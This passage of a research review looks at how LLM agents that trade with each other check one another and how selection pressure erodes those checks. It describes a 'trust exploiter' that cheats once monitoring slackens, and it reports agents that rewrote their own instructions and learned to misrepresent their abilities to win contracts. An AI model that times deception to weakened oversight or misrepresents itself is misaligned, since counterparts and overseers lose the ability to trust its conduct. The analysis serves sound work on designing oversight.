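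Chen concludes that requiring agents to check each other as much as possible could make a system worse when delay is harmful. The game's rules favour that conclusion to some extent, because an agent dies in every round without a decision and one check costs a quarter of an agent's coins. Flash was also an older and smaller model than the best performers, and may have hesitated for reasons unrelated to trust. Checking little isn't enough by itself to score well. GPT-5.4 mini checked little and scored well when D was reliable, but dropped to fourth when D was wrong in the first three games.

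The samples are small, with five series per model for a reliable D and ten for each pattern of mistakes. D also had no reason to deceive anyone. A dishonest partner could give correct answers for a few games, wait for the checks to stop, and then cheat.

### Trust as reduced monitoring

Perret, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling trust from cooperation*, modelled this kind of cheat. They define trust as a decision to monitor a partner less, which lets them measure trust separately from cooperation. Han, Perret and Powers applied the same idea to the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in 2021, and the newer paper extends it to other games and to players that make mistakes.

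Two players play about 50 rounds. Mutual cooperation earns each of them 1 per round and mutual defection earns 0. A player has to pay a monitoring cost to check whether its partner cooperated in a round. Tit-for-tat pays it in every round, while players that always cooperate or always defect never pay it.

Perret and colleagues added two strategies involving trust. The *trusting cooperator* starts by playing tit-for-tat. Once it has seen three more cooperative moves than defections, it monitors a random quarter of rounds and cooperates without looking in the rest. If it catches its partner defecting, it goes back to tit-for-tat for good. The *trust exploiter* cooperates until its partner should have begun to trust it, and then always defects.

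A trusting cooperator facing another one monitors about 15 of 50 rounds. If monitoring a round costs 0.25, the trusting cooperator earns 0.93 per round on average, compared with 0.75 for a tit-for-tat player facing another.

The exploiter defects four times on average before a trusting cooperator notices. Even with the largest temptation in the model, 2 points for cheating a cooperator, it earns only about 10 points over the whole match, while a trusting cooperator in its place would have earned 46. By the paper's payoff formulas, the exploiter does better only if the match lasts ten rounds or fewer. Spot checks deter cheating here because the relationship is long, and future trade serves as the deposit.

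Perret and colleagues studied which strategies would spread in a population of 100 players that tend to copy higher earners. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the trusting cooperator was the most common strategy when the monitoring cost was moderate, while players that always defect were the most common when it was high. Adding the two trust strategies raised cooperation at every monitoring cost tested, even though one of the two cheats.

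Trust made little difference in the *Stag Hunt*, a game in which the best reply to a cooperator is to cooperate. Tit-for-tat players help cooperation get started, and players that always cooperate then take over because they don't lose any payoff to monitoring and nobody gains by exploiting them, so CooperateBots would be harmless in such a game.

Trusting cooperators also handle mistakes better. When two tit-for-tat players meet, one mistaken defection can start a long series of retaliations. A trusting cooperator overlooks any mistake made in a round it doesn't monitor. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the trust strategies raised cooperation most when players made mistakes in 2% to 3% of their moves.

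But less monitoring isn't always better. Perret and colleagues also tried a version that monitors only 4% of rounds once it trusts its partner. This increased cooperation in the games with less temptation to cheat but reduced it in the Prisoner's Dilemma. At that rate, an exploiter could expect to cheat about 21 times over 50 rounds.

The checking rate would need adjusting for small payments. A buyer that made 50 one-cent requests on the 25% schedule would spend 22 cents on 1.5-cent checks, out of a total gain of 25 cents. If it made 5,000 requests and checked one in 1,000 after the first three, it would spend about 12 cents on checks, out of a total gain of $25. That schedule would be safe only with a deposit or some other penalty, because a seller that started cheating after the third request could expect to cheat on about 1,000 requests before the next check.

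People seem to behave somewhat like the trusting cooperator. Perret and colleagues cite an experiment in which players of a repeated investment game monitored their partners less when monitoring cost money, and less often in later rounds.

In the model, lost trust never returns, whereas Chen's models gradually relaxed after a mistake. Perret and colleagues also fixed the trust threshold and the monitoring rate in advance, so their results don't show whether a population would keep monitoring at a useful rate. Among trusting cooperators, a player that monitored 24% of the time would earn slightly more than one that monitored 25% of the time, and one that monitored 23% of the time would earn slightly more again. A CooperateBot has the same advantage among FairBots. Exploiters would eventually stop this decline in monitoring, but perhaps only after the rate had fallen far enough for them to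 spread.

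## Which deployments the selection results describe

The population models assume that agents earning slightly more become more common. This doesn't happen automatically in deployed software, and whoever copies the better earners has to notice a difference in earnings as small as the cost of a check.

Selection could occur when operators replace agents that lose money, developers train models on profit, users switch to better services, or agents rewrite their own instructions.

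### Operators that replace losing agents

In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) gave 20 agents the same arithmetic problem in each of 25 rounds. All the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives. Each started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. When an agent went bankrupt, a new one replaced it, using a reworded copy of the prompt of one of the five most profitable agents. The agents had no memory, and nobody told them the rules or their earnings.

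In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 and tokens were free. In another, each token an agent wrote cost 1 and wrong answers cost nothing. In a control version, the researchers replaced two agents at random each round. They ran each version ten times.

| | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, last round | Tokens, first round | Tokens, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine for wrong answers | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
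| Charge per token | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Random replacement | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

The changes under random replacement were not statistically significant, though rewording alone may favour longer answers. With a charge per token, accuracy collapsed, although no rule rewarded or punished accuracy. Agents that wrote less also reasoned less, and the surviving prompts included phrases such as "You are a silent calculator".

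Checking a counterpart uses tokens too. An operator whose income doesn't depend on whether counterparts cheat could lose its checks in the same way, without anyone deciding to remove them.

The charge in this experiment was very large, however. An agent that wrote 309 tokens paid three times what it earned and went bankrupt within five rounds. The experiment therefore shows fast selection against a large cost, but a cost of one ten-thousandth of the stakes is much harder to detect.

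Suppose two purchasing agents are identical except that one pays a tenth of a cent per deal for a check, and each agent's profit per deal has a standard deviation of $1. The gap between their average profits reaches twice its standard error only after each has made 8 million deals. If the check costs ten cents, 800 deals each are enough. If an operator copies its top earners before then, it is mostly copying agents that were lucky.

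The operator's bill shows the cost of checking without this noise. An engineer who reads that 8 million checks cost $8,000 and caught no cheating can remove them the same day, even though the bill doesn't show the cheating that the checks deterred.

### Training, switching and self-revision

Developers can train a model by rewarding the profit it makes in practice deals. Training averages over many deals, so it can respond to smaller differences in profit than an operator could detect by comparing a few agents. What the model learns depends on the counterparts it practises with. A 1.5-cent check against a $10 loss pays for itself only if at least 0.15% of those counterparts cheat. If none of them cheat and the reward counts the cost of checks, the model learns to skip them.

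Users also select among agents when they switch services, though this selection is probably weak. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) simulated 512 users, each with an assistant built on one of three models and told to be either selfish or collective. In each generation, a user compared payoffs with a random other user and was more likely to copy that user's set-up if it had earned more.

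The main version of the simulation measured payoffs on a scale from 0 to 1. If skipping a check raised an assistant's payoff by 0.0001, a user comparing two assistants would have a 50.0025% chance of switching to the one with the higher payoff. In 40,000 comparisons, users would switch to that assistant about once more than they switched away from it. The simulation also leaves out real users' habits and the trouble of moving their data. *Evaluation of Agents under Simulated AI Marketplace Dynamics* (2026) lists switching costs among the subjects that simulated markets could help economists study.

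Large payoff differences mattered to the simulated users. The assistants played three games in which each player gains by leaving the effort to others. In groups of 64, 9% to 19% of users still had collective assistants at the end, and the groups achieved 4% to 23% of the possible welfare, on a scale from the worst possible total (0%) to the best (100%). In groups of four, 18% to 56% of users still had collective assistants, and the groups achieved 57% to 91% of the possible welfare.

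Selection did not have this effect in a study by Zúñiga Bolívar (2026), in which language models wrote aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for the two-player repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each population started with four agents of each kind and evolved until one kind took over. Cooperative agents took over most often for 10 of the 12 combinations of model and prompt. When 10% of moves were mistakes, aggressive takeovers became more common for all 12 combinations.

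Zúñiga Bolívar doesn't explain why the results differ from those of Willis and colleagues. One likely reason is that a player in a pair can retaliate against a defector, while the players in Willis and colleagues' groups saw only how many others had cooperated. Both experiments show that selection can act on language-model strategies, but neither charged players for information about other players, so they don't test the effect of c.

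Agents that rewrite their own instructions could respond fastest. Pilgrim and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment by Ying and others in which agents bidding for contracts revised their instructions after reflecting on their results. The agents learned to misrepresent their abilities and won more contracts. Such an agent could drop a check as soon as it noticed the cost, without waiting for a slightly better rival to spread. But unlike agents that change only through blind copying, it could also work out what the check was for.

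Researchers disagree about how dangerous such selection is. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) warned that AI systems able to evolve could become a major new stage in evolution, and Boudry (2026) replied that such systems are "domesticated, not feral". The distinction matters for inspection because an operator that breeds its agents chooses what to breed for, and can keep an agent that inspects even if it earns slightly less.

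### Four conditions

The population results are a good guide to a deployment when four conditions hold:

1. The cost-to-stakes ratio is not tiny.
2. Each agent has many dealings.
3. Selection acts on net profit, after the cost of checks and the losses from cheating.
4. Nothing cheaper than inspection protects the parties.

The required ratio of inspection cost to stakes depends on how often operators replace their agents. Under the earlier assumptions, with weekly replacement, an unconditional cooperator that saves 10% of the stakes grows from one agent in 1,000 to half the population in about 16 months. One that saves 1% takes 13 years, or about two years with daily replacement. In a small fleet, chance outweighs a difference of this size unless the inspection cost is well above the drift threshold.

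Many dealings give an operator enough data to compare its agents. But if they are all with the same counterpart, the threat of losing future trade can replace most inspection, so the second condition can undermine the fourth. Selection on net profit also requires that the same party pays for the check and loses when a counterpart cheats. If one company pays for tokens and its customers bear the losses, selection on the company's profit removes checks that are worthwhile for the customers.

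### What can replace inspection

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, compared ways of getting language models to cooperate without reading each other's code. Six models played four games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma, and each had instructions to maximise its own points. The researchers changed the games in four ways:

- **Repetition:** the same players meet again with a probability of 80% after each round, for an average of five rounds.
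- **Reputation:** players change partners each round and see what the new partner did before. In a fuller version, they also see how the partner's earlier partners had behaved.
- **Mediation:** a player can let a third party choose its move. The mediator's plan is public and depends on who else has delegated.
- **Contracts:** players agree on payments between them that depend on their moves.

For mediation and contracts, the models proposed the terms and voted on them. The table gives average payoffs, scaled so that 0% means everyone defects and 100% means everyone cooperates. For the last column, the researchers started with equal shares of the six models and ran 1,000 steps of replicator dynamics, which they interpret as users moving to better-performing models.

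| | Equal shares of six models | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| No change to the game | 7% | 2% |
| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 32% | not calculated |
| Reputation, fuller record | 23% | not calculated |
| Mediation | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 80% | 100% |

Selection reduced cooperation in the unmodified games because more cooperative models, such as GPT-4o, died out. With repetition, mediation or contracts, selection made cooperation nearly universal because models that handled the new rules poorly lost population share. Selection can therefore favour cooperation among agents that inspect nothing, if the rules they interact under already make cooperation profitable.

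Mediation resembles program equilibrium. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a mediator can cooperate on behalf of both players if both delegate, and defect on behalf of a player who delegates alone. Each player needs to understand only one public plan instead of every counterpart's program, so a community could carefully inspect the mediator once and share the result.

These substitutes were free in the experiment. Contracts enforced themselves, mediators did exactly what they had published, and nobody could fake a record. Real versions cost money, and that cost should be compared with c. Tewolde and colleagues did not study games between programs that read each other, which they left for future work, so their results don't rank inspection against the other mechanisms. Everyone defecting also remains an equilibrium under all of them.

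### Six kinds of deployment

The ratios in the table are rough estimates based on the check prices from earlier sections and assumed deal sizes. Each is the cost of a check divided by what the checking party gains from an honest deal.

| | Estimated ratio | Many dealings? | Selection on net profit? | No cheaper substitute? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid calls between software services | 4 for every call, 0.004 with spot checks | Yes | Possible | Partly |
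| Consumer purchases | 0.0015 to 0.045 | For the platform | Partly | No |
| Business procurement | 0.0001 to 0.05 | Sometimes | Weak | No |
| Trading in milliseconds | 0.15, or above 1 with delay | Yes | Strong | No |
| One-off agreements between large companies or states | 0.004 or more | No | None | Sometimes |
| Agents of one operator | 0.15 | Yes | Operator decides | No |

**Paid calls between software services** come closest to meeting all four conditions. Buyers that checked every call would soon disappear, because the short check costs about four times the 0.35 cents that a buyer gains from a median x402 payment. Checking one call in 1,000 would cost only about 0.4% of that gain per call. Under the earlier assumptions, buyers that dropped even those checks would need about 1,700 rounds of replacement to grow from one in 1,000 to half the population, or a little over two months if operators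 replaced agents every hour. Reputation is a poor substitute for checking. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) cites a study of ERC-8004, a standard for recording AI agents' identities and reviews on blockchains. The study flagged 59% to 91% of reviewers on three blockchains as possible members of coordinated campaigns, and found that one fake review, at a median cost of $0.0027 to $0.055, could lift a typical agent above a common trust threshold. *AgentValve*'s own system limits how much buyers can lose to fake identities, but approving a payment costs $0.04 to $0.21, at least five times the median payment.

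**Consumer purchases** can have a low ratio. If an agent buys a $50 item that is worth $60 to the user, the short check costs 0.15% of the $10 gain and the long check 4.5%. Skipping the short check would save 75 cents a year for a user who makes 50 purchases, but $150,000 for a platform that handles 10 million. If the platform pays for the tokens and the user bears the loss from a bad seller, the platform has an incentive to skip checks that benefit the user. The agents in Pilgrim and colleagues' second market had a similar incentive because they earned the same for wrong answers. Card refunds, consumer law and well-known shops already replace much of the inspection, so cheats would gain less from skipped checks than the models predict.

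**Business procurement** involves larger amounts and fewer deals. On a purchase that gains the buyer $5,000, the long check costs about 0.01% of the gain, while an hour of a specialist's time at $250 costs 5%. Suppliers stay honest mainly because of contracts and the value of future orders. *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (Xie, 2026) models the value of future orders. In the model, if a seller's agent asks for more than the buyer's limit, the buyer is less likely to accept later offers, provided it can tell who made the request. Xie also shows that inspection doesn't help when the two agents value an item differently. Suppose both agents' rules leave the buyer 20% of an item's value, but the seller's agent values it at $120,000 and the buyer's at $100,000. The seller asks for $96,000 and the buyer will pay at most $80,000, so they don't reach a deal even if the seller proves it followed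 its rule.

**Trading where milliseconds count** has the strongest selection of the six. Firms can compare programs over thousands of trades a day and stop running the ones that lose money. If a trade earns 10 cents, a 1.5-cent check would take 15% of it, and a language model's answer would usually arrive after the price had moved. But traders on an exchange rarely need to inspect each other, because a clearing house guarantees both sides of the trade. On a blockchain, a single transaction can make both payments or neither. The dilemma is therefore mostly absent here, even though the models' assumptions about selection hold.

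One-off agreements between large companies or states don't form a population, because no operator compares thousands of agents that have each signed one agreement. This is true whatever the ratio of inspection cost to gain. The ratio is 0.004 for the $10,000 inspection of a deal with a $2.5 million gain, but it could be much higher if cheats spend more on hiding when more is at stake. Companies can sue each other, while states often have no court that can enforce a judgment. The trust game describes these cases better than the population models because it relies on each side's reasoning about the other.

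**Agents of one operator** have no reason to cheat each other if the operator judges them by their combined results. The operator can confirm that two agents run the same program by comparing short codes computed from their files, which costs almost nothing. A 1.5-cent review of a 10-cent task has a ratio of 0.15, but such reviews guard against mistakes rather than betrayal. The dilemma returns if the operator ranks agents by individual scores. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) warns that competition inside such a population creates an incentive to cut safety overhead, even when no agent intends to.

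### Habits that carry over to a large deal

The same agent can face several of these situations. Suppose it makes a million one-cent purchases from honest sellers, then one $10,000 purchase with a 20% chance that the seller cheats. At 1.5 cents a check, checking everything costs $15,000, while checking nothing costs $2,000 on average. An agent that must treat every purchase the same way therefore does better never to check. A rule that checks only purchases above $100 costs 1.5 cents in total.

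Selection may not preserve this better rule. If only one agent in 10,000 makes a large purchase before its operator replaces it, the other 9,999 earn the same with or without the rule. Random rewording can then delete the rule from their prompts, just as a tit-for-tat player can lose a punishment state that it never uses. Selection for shorter answers could also remove the rule along with other reasoning.

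Language models' behaviour can change as the stakes grow. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) had five models play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma against copies of themselves. Multiplying all the payoffs by factors from 0.01 to 1,000 should make no difference in theory, but it changed how much the models cooperated, often in opposite directions for different models. At the smallest scales, all five cooperated more when told they were selfish than when told they were cooperative, and two of them reversed this at larger scales. A model's behaviour in small deals is therefore an unreliable guide to its behaviour in large ones. In a poker-like game in *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), most models took fewer risks as the cost of entering each hand rose, but by different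 amounts.

Work on risk aversion provides evidence on habits that developers train on purpose. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) wanted agents that prefer a sure $40 to a coin flip for $100, but still take a 75% chance of $600 over a sure $5. Such an agent would handle the mixed case well. By their formula, it would pay about 0.1 cents to avoid a 0.1% chance of losing $1, the same as an agent that cares only about averages. It would pay up to about $9,300 to avoid a 0.1% chance of losing $10,000, although the average loss is only $10. It would therefore skip most checks on small deals and buy nearly any check on a large one, without needing a separate rule.

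Teaching this disposition works only partly. Dhoot and colleagues report an earlier finding that models trained on low-stakes examples only partly kept the preference when payoffs were much larger. They instead trained models to act as if they always had a written description of a risk-averse character. When they changed the question format, the best versions of two Qwen models trained this way made the intended choice 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46% to 57% for versions trained on example answers. On two Gemma models, the versions trained on example answers did as well or better, and the larger Gemma model trained on the description was too cautious about gambles it should have accepted.

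None of these experiments let an agent get used to skipping checks on many small deals and then offered it a large deal with a check it could buy. Chen's escape-room games came closest, since the models checked a reliable partner less over time, but the stakes stayed the same. Until somebody runs that test, an operator can avoid relying on the agent's habits by putting the threshold for checking in code outside the prompt, where selection on the agent's wording can't remove it.
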